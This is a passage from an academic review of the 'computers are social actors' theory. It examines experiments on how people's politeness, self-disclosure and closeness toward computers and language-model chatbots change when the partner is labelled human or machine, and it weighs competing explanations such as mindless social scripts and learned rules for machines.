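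In Johnson and Gardner's 2007 experiment, 60 Australian students worked alone, on a team of people, or on a team that included the computer. Experienced users enjoyed the tasks more on either kind of team. But when the computer was their teammate, they thought less of its information and moved their own rankings away from the computer's. Johnson and Gardner still count this as a social response, because people sometimes judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. That explanation is possible, but it can make the theory hard to refute, because the opposite result was also counted as support in the 1996 teammate study, where students who depended on the computer moved toward its rankings.

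Experience and novelty may not directly conflict. The Stanford students had habits for using a keyboard but probably none for being taught and praised by a computer. People who grew up with talking software may have acquired such habits. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) propose in *Building a Stronger CASA* that people learn scripts specifically for machines.

However, the Munich result fits poorly with a simple novelty account. Only five of the 107 students had been in a robot experiment before, so Pepper must have been new to most of them, yet they showed no clear sign of politeness toward it.

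### The same words under a different label

Even if all of these replications had succeeded, people might still treat computers less socially than they treat one another. The best way to test this is to tell half the participants that their partner is a person and the other half that it is a machine, while keeping the partner's words the same. Any difference between the two groups must then come from the label.

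In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz had 130 students work on the desert survival problem. Each student typed a comment about each item and received a scripted reply, which they were told came from either a student next door or a computer program. Students who thought they were writing to another student wrote about 35 words per comment, compared with 28 for those who thought they were writing to a program. They also made an average of 11.9 remarks that bore on the relationship (compliments, questions, advice, concessions and insults), compared with 2.8. Two readers who did not know what each student had been told guessed it correctly from the transcript 79% of the time.

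The label also affected quarrels. Some partners were bossy and told the student to "put it higher". Assertive students replied with nearly three hostile remarks on average when they thought the partner was a person, but stayed calm when they thought it was a program.

The count of relationship remarks is a little high, because "should be rated higher" counts as advice but is also just part of the task. But students were also friendlier when they thought their partner was a person, so task talk can't explain the whole difference. Shechtman and Horowitz suggest that habit may have produced some social remarks in both groups, and that a wish to build a relationship may have added the rest when the partner seemed human. They say their experiment could not confirm this.

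In Aharoni and Fridlund's *Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (2007), 40 students did a mock job interview in which a recorded voice asked them ten questions. A filter distorted the voice so that it could pass for a person or a computer. Students who believed the interviewer was human smiled during 13% of questions, compared with 8% for those who believed it was a computer, and filled silences during 47%, compared with 28%. The two groups did not differ in what they said about the interviewer or their own feelings, but with only 20 students in each group, only a large difference would have been noticeable. Both groups liked the interviewer better if it had given them the job.

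Johnson and Gardner describe a similar split in a study by Morkes, Kernal and Nass. People found a supposed computer as funny, likeable and cooperative as a supposed person and made just as many jokes to it, but they laughed more, made more sociable comments and spent longer on the task with the supposed person. Questionnaires may therefore miss part of a label's effect, because people can rate a program as highly as a person and still put less effort into the conversation.

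The label of human or program mattered much less in the experiment by von der Pütten and colleagues. They had 83 adults in Los Angeles talk to an animated woman on a screen, who asked three questions, the last about the biggest disappointment of their lives. Some participants believed she copied another person's movements, and others believed she was a program. She nodded as half of each group spoke and only stared at the rest.

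Participants used almost twice as many words when the character nodded, an average of 226 against 119, and felt more strongly that they and the character were aware of each other. They also thought the nodding character was weaker and more naive, perhaps because she agreed with everything. The only detectable effect of the label was that people who believed they were talking to a program felt somewhat more scared or ashamed afterwards.

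These results count against a rival to CASA, Blascovich's threshold model, in which a person always has social influence but a program has it only if it behaves realistically enough. If the model were right, the staring program should have done worse than the other three versions, but it did not. Despite the paper's title, the experiment does not show that the label is irrelevant. Each of the four groups had only about 20 people, and von der Pütten and colleagues note that finding no difference cannot prove there is none. Fox and colleagues pooled experiments of this kind in a 2015 meta-analysis and found that, on the whole, people respond more strongly to a character they believe a human controls.

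### Closeness to a language model

More recent experiments measure something nearer to intimacy. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used an exercise in which two strangers answer the same increasingly personal questions and read each other's answers. The 492 participants were students at German universities, mostly in their early twenties. They took part online for about 15 minutes, then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning greater closeness.

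Participants received prewritten answers, either from six real students or from six fictional students created by PaLM 2, a Google language model. When everyone believed their partner was human, participants felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students after the personal questions (4.48 against 3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners whose answers had more of these words. After small talk, closeness did not differ significantly.

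The researchers then told other participants that their partner was an AI. Average closeness was 3.72 with this label and 4.17 with the human one, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. People also wrote less when they thought their partner was an AI, 182 words compared with 198. Their closeness still rose by about one point on the nine-point scale during the exercise, compared with 1.2 points for those who thought their partner was human. These averages imply that more than half of the final gap was there before the personal questions began, so the label seems to have lowered people's initial closeness more than it limited the later increase.

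When answers were labeled honestly, average closeness was about 3.7 for AI answers and 3.85 for human answers, a comparison Kleinert and colleagues do not stress. So the AI's more personal writing made up for most of the closeness lost to the AI label. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers did not test this difference.

The set-up was strange for participants who believed their partner was an AI, because the partner gave its age, home town and field of study. The stored answers also could not respond to anything the participant wrote, and the model that produced them was already out of date when the study was published. A live chatbot that responded to what people told it might produce more closeness, however it was labelled.

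The pattern is similar for feeling understood. Kleinert and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which people preferred an AI's response to an emotional situation over a human's until they learned that an AI had written it, at which point their preference reversed.

### What the label effect implies

The size of the label effect depends on the situation. Shechtman and Horowitz's students made four times as many relationship remarks when they thought they were talking to a person, whereas the German participants wrote only 9% more. The tasks differed, and so did what people expected of computers. In 2003 there was little point in complimenting a program, because it could not understand the compliment, but by 2024 many people would have expected it to reply.

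Later tests support CASA only in part. Telling people that their partner is a machine usually changes how they respond, so they do use that information, and the media equation does not hold literally. But knowing does not remove the social response. People who believe they are dealing with software still talk more when it nods, like it better when it accepts them and feel closer after it has told them about itself. Those results are the firmest part of the later evidence. It is now doubtful that people are polite to desktop computers or that printed praise has social effects on children, and the evidence on returning favours is too mixed to rely on.

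The closeness people still feel when told their partner is an AI may not come entirely from applying social rules without thinking. People might feel closer to an "AI" after reading eight personal answers for the same reason that readers feel close to the narrator of a novel. Kleinert and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had no group that read the answers without a supposed partner.

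Companion chatbot users are like the participants who got the AI label, since they normally know from the start that they are talking to a chatbot. If the German result is a fair guide, that knowledge modestly reduces how close they feel at the beginning, and a chatbot that writes warmly can make up most of the difference. Users can begin to feel close to a chatbot while knowing it is not a person, at least within a quarter of an hour.

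## The case that unthinking social rules are enough

A defender of the original theory would expect people to feel close to a partner they know is a machine, because they can know this without thinking about it in the second or two between reading a friendly message and warming to it. On this view, closeness to a chatbot needs no separate psychological explanation. It develops from the same response that makes people polite to computers, when the cues are better and the conversations continue.

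### How a cue sets off a habit

Suppose a chatbot begins the evening by asking a user how her job interview went. On the mindlessness explanation, four things then happen:

1. She notices a social cue, in this case a question about something that matters to her.
2. The cue brings a familiar category to mind, perhaps a friend asking after her day.
3. The category brings its script with it. People give a friend who asks an honest answer, and often some thanks.
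4. She replies without checking the category against everything else she knows, including that the question came from software.

The explanation depends on the fourth step. She still knows what a chatbot is, but the fact has no influence on what she types.

In *Computer says no*, a study of why people defer to digital systems, Weggemans (2025) uses Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's idea that a familiar situation automatically activates its script. Weggemans also draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's view that people explicitly ask themselves what is going on only when something confuses them. If so, a fluent chatbot should produce more mindlessness than a clumsy one. ELIZA's successors must have misunderstood people often enough to remind them that they were talking to a program. A language model that follows the conversation gives its user few reasons to ask what is going on.

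Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, applied Langer's idea to a decade of CASA experiments. They attributed the gender stereotypes to an overuse of human categories, and the specialist television results to "premature cognitive commitments", in which a person accepts a label at first sight and does not question it later. This second idea may be the most useful for understanding companion chatbots. A user who accepts the chatbot as a kind of friend on the first evening, when little depends on it, may never have a reason to reconsider.

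### Old brains and learned habits

Reeves and Nass traced the same responses much further back. They argued that for nearly all of the 200,000 years *Homo sapiens* has existed, anything that behaved socially was a person. People could therefore safely treat it as one automatically, and their brains never needed a way to tell real partners from simulated ones. Reeves and Nass illustrated this with a congressional hearing on television violence at which the entertainer Shari Lewis had her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, make a statement. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop, and as the story goes, none of the senators laughed right away.

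Reeves and Nass point out that a frightened viewer can override the response by repeating that it is only a movie, but then has trouble following the plot. Similarly, a chatbot user who reminds herself at every reply that nobody is there will have a poor conversation, which is a good reason to stop reminding herself.

A related argument is that natural selection should favour people who see agents too readily, because failing to notice a lion can be fatal, while a false alarm caused by wind in the grass does little harm. This may help explain why a chatbot seems like somebody. It does not explain why anyone would confide in one, because it would not be sensible to befriend a possible predator.

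The evolutionary argument also does not explain responses to text well. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and most people's ancestors could not read until much more recently, so brains can hardly have evolved to treat sentences on a screen as a sign that someone is present. People must have learned that response, as well as the etiquette of a tutoring session.

The case is therefore stronger if it rests mainly on learned habits, with evolution adding a general readiness to treat anything responsive as social. An explanation based on habits is also compatible with Heyselaar's failure to replicate the politeness result, because people can unlearn habits.

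### The explanations that Nass and colleagues rejected

CASA researchers settled on mindlessness partly by ruling out other explanations, including ignorance. Reeves and Nass describe preschool children who see a bag of popcorn on television and expect the popcorn to spill if an adult turns the set upside down. If adults were polite to computers because of a similar mistake, experience should correct it. But experience did not correct it in the Stanford students or in Johnson and Gardner's experienced users. Ignorance does not explain how people respond to companion chatbots either, since users normally know they are talking to a program.

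Sincere anthropomorphism, the belief that computers have human traits, would also explain the results, but participants denied holding it, and Reeves and Nass call it rare. Nass and Moon's strict definition made this explanation easy to dismiss. The definition may leave out users who half believe that a chatbot cares, or who believe it late at night but not the next morning.

The denials were also about desktop computers in the 1990s. In the Elon University survey, some of the companion users who agreed that AI cared about them may have meant only that it acts as if it cares. Others probably meant what they said, so sincere belief is again a possible explanation in their case.

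People might also be responding to the human being behind the software. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this by giving everyone the same session with a computer but telling some people that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people had the programmer in mind all along, both groups should have responded the same way. The two groups responded differently, so people do seem to treat the machine itself as their partner. But this result also weakens the claim that the responses are mindless, because people whose responses change with a description of the source must be taking in that description.

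Nass and Moon also ruled out intentional social responses, in which people knowingly treat a machine as a person, again largely because participants denied doing this.

### From politeness to intimacy

Politeness is very different from intimacy, and self-disclosure is the best link between them. When one person reveals something personal, the other usually does the same, and both may reveal a little more next time. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) tested whether a computer could use this rule to get personal information from consumers.

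People were more likely to reveal intimate information when the computer first disclosed something about itself, and when the questions moved gradually from the harmless to the personal. The computer's disclosures were facts about its hardware. In one case it told the person that most users never needed its top speed, so it seldom got to work at its full potential, and then asked about the person's biggest disappointment in life. In a second experiment, Moon found evidence that such exchanges affected how people behaved in later interactions, which matters for the case because a bond needs responses that carry over from one interaction to the next.

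Neither effect has to be social. Designers of paper questionnaires put the easy questions first because people who have begun to answer tend to continue. The computer's remarks may also have shown people what sort of answer to give. But a remark about processor speed is a poor example of how to describe a personal disappointment, and the rule of answering one disclosure with another explains the result more simply.

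In 2018, Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner asked whether confiding in a chatbot does people as much good as confiding in a person. Ho describes the study in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*. The researchers asked some participants to talk about a concern and how they felt about it, and others to describe their schedule for the day. Everyone chatted with a person, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot. Chatbots at the time could not respond well enough to emotional disclosure, and using a person in every chat kept the quality of the replies constant.

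People who talked about their feelings came away in a better mood and more optimistic than those who described their schedules, and they felt better understood and warmer toward their partner. These benefits were the same whether they believed the partner was a person or a chatbot, and they disclosed as much to either. Feeling understood is part of intimacy, so this result is much closer to intimacy than a polite rating is. Ho attributes it to people's instinctive tendency to react to a computer partner as they would to a human one.

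Ho's study had 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper on the ethics of a companion chatbot. With about 25 people in each of its four groups, the study was too small to show that two conditions are equal, and it could easily have missed a label effect as small as the one Kleinert and colleagues later found. *Digital Confessions*, a larger experiment with 286 people, also compared a chatbot with a human partner and found no difference in how intimate the participants considered their own disclosures.

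Ho warned in 2018 that the findings assumed a chatbot that could respond as well as a person. This was unrealistic then but is much less so now, so the experiment is a better guide to today's chatbots than to those of 2018.

Ho's (2018) doctoral work, *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions*, varied whether the partner's replies were validating or invalidating, and whether people believed the partner was a chatbot or a human. Only the kind of reply affected their immediate reactions, which fits mindlessness well. But how people disclosed, and their well-being afterwards, depended on who they thought the partner was. An unthinking rule may therefore govern how a conversation feels, while beliefs about the partner shape its later effects. A theory of how conversations build bonds needs to explain those lasting effects.

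### How small responses might add up

A hypothetical user can illustrate the full argument. On the first evening, the chatbot says something about itself and asks about her week, and she tells it more than she had planned. It then praises how she handled a difficult colleague. As in Fogg and Nass's flattery study, the praise makes her like the chatbot more, even if she knows the praise is empty.

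A week later the chatbot asks whether the colleague has calmed down. Remembering takes attention, which people mostly give to those they care about, so she has learned to treat being remembered as a sign of caring. The chatbot made no effort to remember the colleague, but she applies the rule without checking for that.

The chatbot also remembers what she says, so the more she tells it, the more it can ask about, and the more she would have to explain to anyone else. After some months it can draw on more details of her life than most of her friends can. Her closeness to it is then a sum of small responses, and she would defend hardly any of them if somebody made her think about them.

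This also answers the objection that nobody could stay inattentive for a year. For the argument to hold, she only has to be inattentive for a moment each time a message arrives. In between, she can have an entirely accurate view of language models, and that may not change how she responds the next evening.

Moon's result supports the first link in this chain, but disclosure does not always lead to liking. Park, Lee and Yoon, of Yonsei University, varied how much a computer character disclosed and how intimate its disclosures were. People matched the character in both amount and intimacy. Yet the more intimate its disclosures, the less they liked and trusted it. They also expected to become closer in the long run to a character that kept to general remarks at a first meeting. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* describes later findings as mixed. In some studies, a self-disclosing chatbot encouraged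 users to share deeper thoughts over time, while in another, deep, reciprocal disclosure did not create intimacy.

A defender of the paradigm can reply that people also back away from a stranger who confides too much too soon, so the Korean participants were still applying a social rule. This reply is fair and fits the prediction about the long run, but it abandons the simple claim that more cues mean more closeness. It also lets the theory explain liking and disliking equally well, unless someone specifies in advance which rule will apply.

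### Attempts to observe mindlessness

For most of CASA's history, researchers inferred mindlessness from participants' denials and did not measure it. In *Anthropomorphism of computers*, Kim and Sundar tried to measure it by asking two kinds of question about a website. They took agreement that the site was humanlike or lifelike as a sign of mindful anthropomorphism, and agreement that it was likeable or friendly as a sign of mindless anthropomorphism. But a person can also call a website friendly after careful thought. In *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots*, Bhatti and Robert still ask researchers to separate the two kinds and find ways to measure each.

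Eun-Ju Lee, a former doctoral student of Nass's, used flattery to test the competing explanations. If people respond to praise because the computer seems human, a more humanlike computer should flatter more effectively. If they respond because they are not thinking, flattery should work better on people who seldom reason things through and on people who are busy with something else.

*What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers* (Lee, 2010) reports two experiments, the first of which gave little support to either explanation. Cartoon characters made people rate the computer more highly overall but did not strengthen the effects of flattery. The less analytical participants, who should have been the easiest to flatter, were less likely to accept the computer's suggestions after it had flattered them, while the more analytical participants showed no such tendency.

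In the second experiment, participants found the flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments. They also became more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. When they had another task to do at the same time, the suspicion disappeared.

That last result is some of the best evidence that unthinking social rules are enough. It suggests that doubting a machine takes attention, as Reeves and Nass had said, and that distracted people stop doubting. But the participants without a second task thought about the praise and still liked the computer, even though they distrusted it. If chatbot users are similar, their warmth does not depend on inattention, which would make the response more robust than the theory claims but not mindless.

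In a related trivia-game experiment, *How speech type and users’ cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), flattery had no more effect in a recorded human voice than in a synthetic one. This counts against anthropomorphism as an explanation. It also challenges the expectation that every additional cue strengthens a social response, though people did rate the human-voiced computer more positively and follow its suggestions more.

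Xu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies*, took a different approach and favored mindlessness as the explanation. They recruited 1,177 people online and kept the 834 who passed their attention checks. The participants considered 14 technologies, from hardcover books and pagers to chatbots and humanoid robots.

One group first ticked the social cues each technology could present, such as a voice or eye gaze, and the human qualities it might seem to have, such as companionship. They then compared pairs of technologies, judging, for example, how much a television and a book differed in trustworthiness and in making them feel that they and the technology were communicating. The other group made the comparisons first, without any prompt to think about cues. The researchers used the answers to draw a map for each group, placing technologies close together if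 people judged them similar.

Xu and colleagues reasoned that if social responses require deliberate thought about cues, people without the prompt should produce a different map. The maps were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.94 for the sense of a social partner and 0.90 for trust. They concluded that people without the prompt had processed the cues without thinking about them.

This conclusion goes further than the data support. Participants spent about half an hour filling in a questionnaire rather than using the technologies, and it is hard to compare a pager with a Tamagotchi without thinking. The maps would match if both groups thought about their answers, or if everyone simply knew that a robot is less like a paperback than a tablet is. In the group without the prompt, cues accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the sense of a social partner, a result just short of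 statistical significance, and did not reliably predict trust. Xu and colleagues themselves call it premature to reject the mindful explanation.

### Rules about machines

*Minding the source* (Lee and Lin, 2025) discusses a contradiction between CASA and a newer idea, the machine heuristic. This is a quick assumption about machines, such as that they are accurate and impartial. Lee points out that heuristics influence people most when they think least. Inattentive people should therefore rely more on these assumptions and treat machines less like people, the opposite of what CASA predicts.

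Lee's solution is that people apply the machine heuristic only when something unexpected makes them pay attention to the source. Mindlessness would then still explain how people respond in smooth conversations, but Lee says the model still needs testing.

Defenders can also cite *Normalizing AI* (Jung, Piercy and Spence, 2026), which found that people recognised whether a source was human or AI but did not systematically change their evaluations. The label affected evaluations only among people who believed strongly in the machine heuristic. This resembles the fourth step of the mechanism, in which a person has the information and does not use it. The pattern is not general, since people did use the information in several of the label experiments described earlier.

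### How many cues are enough?

Nass and Moon held that an object must present "enough cues" to trigger a mindless response, but they did not say how many that is. Without an independent measure, the explanation risks being circular, because whether people respond socially becomes the only test of whether the cues were enough. Nass and Moon admitted that their account did not pinpoint when and why mindless behaviour would occur.

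Lombard and Xu tried to repair this using their ranking of cues. They proposed that a technology with many strong cues, such as a lifelike robot with a face and a voice, should produce mindless responses. When people treat something with few cues as a person, as when drivers name their cars, they should do so mindfully. This is an improvement because the prediction can be tested and found false.

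There is some evidence against the view that unthinking social rules are enough. In *Rethinking the mindfulness and mindlessness in media evocation of human–machine communication*, Wang, Luo and Liu (2026) interviewed people about Nomi, a small robot in their cars. Nomi's voice and facial expressions should produce mindless responses if the theory is right, but most participants interacted with it mindfully and described it as something between a pet and a friend. Defenders can reasonably reply that asking someone about her robot makes her think about it, and Reeves and Nass warned from the start that people cannot report an unconscious response. But the same warning would protect the theory against evidence from any interview.

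Lombard and Xu make their theory harder to refute in other ways. They hold that every media technology has at least some potential to evoke a social response, and they find a subtle social element even in a hammer. When a study shows that people do not treat machines as humans, Lombard and Xu reply that people also treat children, strangers and friends differently. That is true, but a theory that fits any difference in how people treat humans and machines cannot explain why one user feels close to a chatbot and another does not.

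### Small favours and large ones

Langer's own research suggests another limit, which is that people act mindlessly only when little is at stake. In the best-known experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, somebody asked people at a copying machine to let her go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a bare request, and 93% agreed when she added that she had to make copies. That reason explains nothing, since everyone at a copying machine has to make copies, but it worked as well as a real one. When the favour was large, agreement stayed at 24% with the empty reason and rose to 42% only with a real one.

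Most CASA experiments involve only small favours. A student gives up nothing by rating a computer kindly, and only a few minutes by comparing colours. Telling a company's software about a marriage, or spending an hour with it every evening, looks more like the large favour, where people begin to consider the reasons they are given. If mindlessness stops when the stakes rise, it should stop well before a user is attached enough to a chatbot to grieve its loss.

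The best reply is that he never faced a large request. His year of evenings came from many small ones, such as a question about his day, and answering each took about as much effort as letting someone with a few pages go first. Moon's gradual sequence shows how people can come to give an intimate answer they might have refused at the start. The copying-machine experiment also concerned a decision, and people don't decide to feel warmth.

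This reply explains how people come to form a bond better than it explains the bond itself. Most users of companion chatbots eventually think about why they use one, for example when a subscription comes up for renewal or a friend asks what they see in it. Inattention therefore cannot fully explain why some of them continue.

### Predictions about memory, time and loss

If unthinking social rules are enough, appearing to remember users should work as well as remembering them. A chatbot that asked every returning user whether things had got any better would sound attentive to most of them, even if it had stored nothing about them. Stored notes would help mainly by supplying more such cues and preventing mistakes. Mistakes should be damaging, because a question about a sister the user does not have interrupts her automatic social response and makes her notice that she is talking to a chatbot.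 Telling users how the memory works should make very little difference, since they would understand the explanation and still feel remembered.

If unthinking social rules are enough, closeness should grow over time, or at least not fade. Well-practised habits do not wear off with use, so warmth should last as long as the cues do. It would count against the theory if users felt less warmth toward a chatbot whose manner had not changed. Lombard and Xu mention one finding that points that way. People let a short robot come closer than a tall one at a single meeting, but the difference faded when the meetings continued for three weeks. However, they regard size as a weak cue, and a chatbot's replies should be a stronger one.

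The most distinctive predictions are about loss. This account predicts that users' distress depends on a chatbot's social cues rather than on the model that produces them. Users should not mind if a company replaces the entire model but keeps the chatbot's manner the same. They should be upset if the same model turns cold, which fits the man who grieved after an update. But his grief should end as soon as another chatbot offers the same name, tone and knowledge of his life, because the cues trigger the rules regardless of which machine supplies them.

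If habits set off by cues were enough, a partner that no longer gives any cues should also stop mattering. Lombard and Xu point to Jibo, a home robot whose supporting servers shut down, and suggest that owners may still value such a device as a companion. If they do, those habits cannot be the reason, because a silent robot offers hardly any cues.

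## The case that people have learned new rules for machines

The explanation so far has assumed that people treat machines by rules they learned from one another. But someone who has spent years giving orders to a phone, arguing with customer-service bots and chatting with language models has also had practice with machines. Gambino and colleagues argue that this practice can produce human-media scripts, which are routines that people learn from dealing with machines and follow with as little thought as they give to ordering in a restaurant.

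In this proposal, people still apply social rules to machines mindlessly, but the rules come from a different source. Other researchers have taken up the proposal widely, and the database Scopus lists 395 citations of the paper by Gambino and colleagues.

### Which machines the theory covers

Gambino and colleagues first narrow the theory to what they call media agents, technologies with enough social cues to seem a possible source of social interaction. They take the two conditions in this definition from Nass's own work.

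Nass and Moon require that an object give enough cues to prompt a social response. Gluing googly eyes to a stapler does not meet this requirement. Gambino and colleagues think no general threshold is possible, because a few shapes resembling eyes and a mouth may get a social response from a baby but not from an adult.

The other condition is that people see the machine as a source of communication, not just a channel for it. A telephone produces a human voice, but the source is the person at the other end. A companion chatbot normally meets both conditions, though it can fail the second. A user who reads an oddly cold reply and thinks "the company has changed something" is treating the chatbot, for that moment, as a channel for the company's decisions.

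### From more practice to new scripts

The argument starts from changes in people, in machines and in how often they interact. Fewer than 40% of American households had a computer in 1997, and more than 80% did in 2016. The share of American adults with a smartphone rose from 35% to 81% between 2011 and 2019. Experience with these devices may affect what people expect of a media agent, and whether they respond to it automatically or think first.

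Machines now present more cues than the Stanford computers, which mostly displayed text. A modern robot can gesture, change its expression and move closer. Many systems also personalise their behaviour, and Gambino and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people responded more socially to a robot that did so.

Encounters with machines have also become routine. Someone with a voice assistant in her kitchen may talk to it every day, whereas the typical participant in a CASA study used the computer in a single session. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) adds that CASA's designers did not have in mind chatbots that personalise their replies and keep a record of the user.

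People form scripts by meeting similar situations again and again, and these changes have made talking to a machine one of those situations. The routine people use with each other also suits machines poorly in some ways. One example in the paper is that media agents lack feelings, so a person who has learned this doesn't need to make the effort to spare them. After enough repetition she no longer has to think about this, and she follows the new routine as mindlessly as she did the old one.

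That last step is the weakest. Gambino and colleagues point out that people's responses change over several meetings with a machine and then become systematic, and they infer that people apply the new scripts mindlessly. But someone who has consciously decided not to bother thanking Alexa will behave just as systematically. Gambino and colleagues do consider that participants in the studies that found no CASA effect may have realized their partner was a machine and deliberately treated it as one. They then pursue the other explanation, that people had learned different scripts, without ruling out the first.

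Scripts take time to learn, so the theory treats time as a variable, which CASA never did. Gambino and colleagues describe this as the crucial goal of their extension and ask for studies that follow people over repeated interactions. Such studies could test the theory, which predicts that first-time chatbot users will apply only the rules they learned with people, while experienced users will depart from those rules in similar ways. Gambino and colleagues also suggest that people could eventually carry habits learned with computers into their dealings with one another and begin to treat each other like computers.

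### Richer cues and "deeper" responses

Researchers often describe today's chatbots as intensifying the effects that CASA found. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that generative AI has "dramatically amplified" them, but this is background to their interviews and they did not measure it. The human-media script paper does not make the same claim, nor does it say that richer AI agents cause deeper social processing.

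The paper claims instead that extra cues are "likely activating a broader range of social scripts". With a robot that can frown and step closer, people may apply rules about faces and personal space as well as conversation, without putting more thought or feeling into each one. Gambino and colleagues also suggest that people process a more humanlike machine faster. They cite an experiment in which people took longer to judge a computer character when its face and voice did not match, one being humanlike and the other artificial. That result concerns consistency as much as humanlikeness, and speed is a sign of habit rather than of deeper thought or feeling.

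If people learn separate rules for machines, their responses to machines may even come to look less like their responses to people, however humanlike the machines become. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes human-media scripts as "replacing" human ones. The original claim is only that people may use scripts of either kind.

In their Media Are Social Actors framework, Lombard and Xu explain much more directly how richer cues might strengthen responses. They call the strongest cues, such as a face, primary and weaker ones, such as language and movement, secondary. Even a secondary cue may contribute something. For example, a water bottle labeled "drink me" may seem a little more social than one labeled "drink it". Their nine propositions include that people respond more socially to a technology when it has more cues and when its cues are more humanlike,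 and that the cues' humanlikeness matters more than their number.

In this framework, people also respond mindlessly when there are many strong cues and mindfully when there are few, so richer cues should strengthen the response while reducing the thought behind it. Psychologists usually use "deeper processing" to mean more thought, so even this framework supports calling the response "stronger" but not "deeper". Stronger and deeper responses are hard to tell apart in practice. *Exploring Interactions Between Trust, Anthropomorphism, and Relationship Development in Voice Assistants* (2021) notes that researchers struggled to establish whether people were forming deeper relationships with voice assistants or reacting mindlessly to speech.

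Lombard and Xu have to rely on social signals, their term for meanings that people read into a combination of cues, to explain responses to a text-only companion chatbot. One signal is responsiveness, which people may infer from the timing of replies and from whether each message follows from the last. Others are personality and uniqueness, which people may need long contact with a technology to perceive. Social signals help the framework explain responses to chatbots but make cues harder to count. If a chatbot asks how yesterday's dentist appointment went, a researcher has to decide whether the question is one cue, several cues or a signal. Lombard and Xu also allow that people develop "flexible and even unique social rules" for machines, which brings their view close to the idea of human-media scripts.

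Ratan, Jang and colleagues, including Gambino, tested cue richness with rental scooters in *CASA renovations* (2025). They ran an online experiment with videos and a field experiment with real users to see whether social cues in the rental app would change how people regarded the scooter, a separate machine. The cues led to more positive attitudes toward the scooter, possibly because people then saw it as more humanlike.

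So richer cues can improve people's opinion of a machine, and the effect can apparently spread to another, unchanged machine. The original CASA would predict this result as readily as either extension, so it does not support one theory over another. The result also concerns attitudes to a scooter, which are very different from closeness.

### A missing goodbye and a secret

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she regrets getting married, something she has never told anyone, and a minute later closes the app without saying goodbye. If she had done this to a friend in person, the friend would have been baffled.

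A human script can account for both the missing goodbye and the secret. Friends who text each other all day seldom say goodbye, because the conversation never quite ends, and she may be treating the chatbot as one of those friends. Telling it a secret follows the rule Moon tested in 2000, that people respond to a personal disclosure with one of their own. The chatbot had said something about itself and asked gentle questions, and she answered as she would have answered a friend.

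A human-media script also accounts for both acts. She has learned from years of using software that closing an app offends nobody and that the conversation will still be there tomorrow. She may also have learned that it is safe to tell a machine a secret. Lew and Walther (2022), in *Social Scripts and Expectancy Violations*, quote Sundar's account of the machine heuristic, which includes the assumption that machines "do not gossip like some humans". On this reading, she is both rude and frank because nobody is there to be hurt or to judge her.

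The second account is neater, but a neat explanation after the fact is weak evidence. The two accounts predict different behavior in other situations. If she is following the rules of texting, she should say goodbye when she speaks to the same chatbot aloud, as people do on the telephone, and she should confide more when it tells her about itself. If she is following rules for machines, she should skip the goodbye there too, and confide just as readily in a chatbot that says nothing about itself. She should also become more guarded when she learns that company staff can read her conversations, although people are guarded with friends who can't keep secrets too.

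A person who is polite to a voice assistant may not be following a script. Fortunati and Edwards (2021), in *Moving Ahead With Human-Machine Communication*, describe students who object when classmates are abusive to female-voiced assistants, because they think these systems represent women. Such students are polite to Alexa for a reason they can state, much as people handle a flag carefully out of respect for a country. An observer could easily attribute their politeness to habit.

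Some evidence suggests that people drop courtesies with chatbots but still express emotion. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with their messages to chatbots running on language models. A language model scored each message from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and 5.3% higher on grammar, but the two sets did not differ significantly in how much information they contained or how strongly they expressed emotion.

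The pattern resembles the woman's evening, in a milder form, but Zhang and Yu did not set out to test script theory. The messages came from real customer service, so the people who reached a chatbot may have differed from those who reached a human agent, or had different problems. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) also found that people mostly took a neutral tone with AI assistants and were seldom polite. It compared them with simulated users, which were almost always polite, so it cannot show that people are less polite to an assistant than to a busy shop clerk.

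People may also combine the two kinds of rule. *Everything Counts* (2025) analyses recordings of people talking in the presence of a robot. In one, a man saying goodbye to the robot leans toward it and speaks a little more slowly, loudly and clearly than in the surrounding conversation. Saying goodbye is a human custom, but he has adapted it to a listener that may not catch what he says.

### Scripts that could explain anything

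A researcher can attribute the woman's not saying goodbye to a human-media script, but could have attributed a goodbye to a human script. Unless somebody has described the script in advance, neither outcome can count as evidence against the extended theory.

Lew and Walther made this objection in 2022. They noted that the original paper gave no examples of how a study could test or measure the difference between human scripts and scripts for machines. Gambino and colleagues also treat opposite findings as signs that people's rules for machines develop over time. In one study they cite, people's trust in a smartphone assistant grew over two months, and in another, children's social responses to robots declined.

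The same problem arises with self-disclosure. Lew and Walther report that Mou and Xu analyzed chat transcripts and found that people disclosed more to humans than to chatbots. That would fit a script in which machines do not understand personal matters, but the opposite result would have fit a script in which machines do not gossip.

Researchers have the same freedom when they interpret other results. *One size fits all?* reports that people did not show robots the same consideration as they showed humans, even when the researchers adapted the task for robots. The paper treats this as evidence against CASA, but a supporter of the extension could call it a human-media script. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) discusses an earlier study in which people rated irony from an early AI system as about as intentional as human irony. It suggests that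 they were mindlessly applying human scripts, but if the ratings had been lower, a supporter could have explained them with a human-media script.

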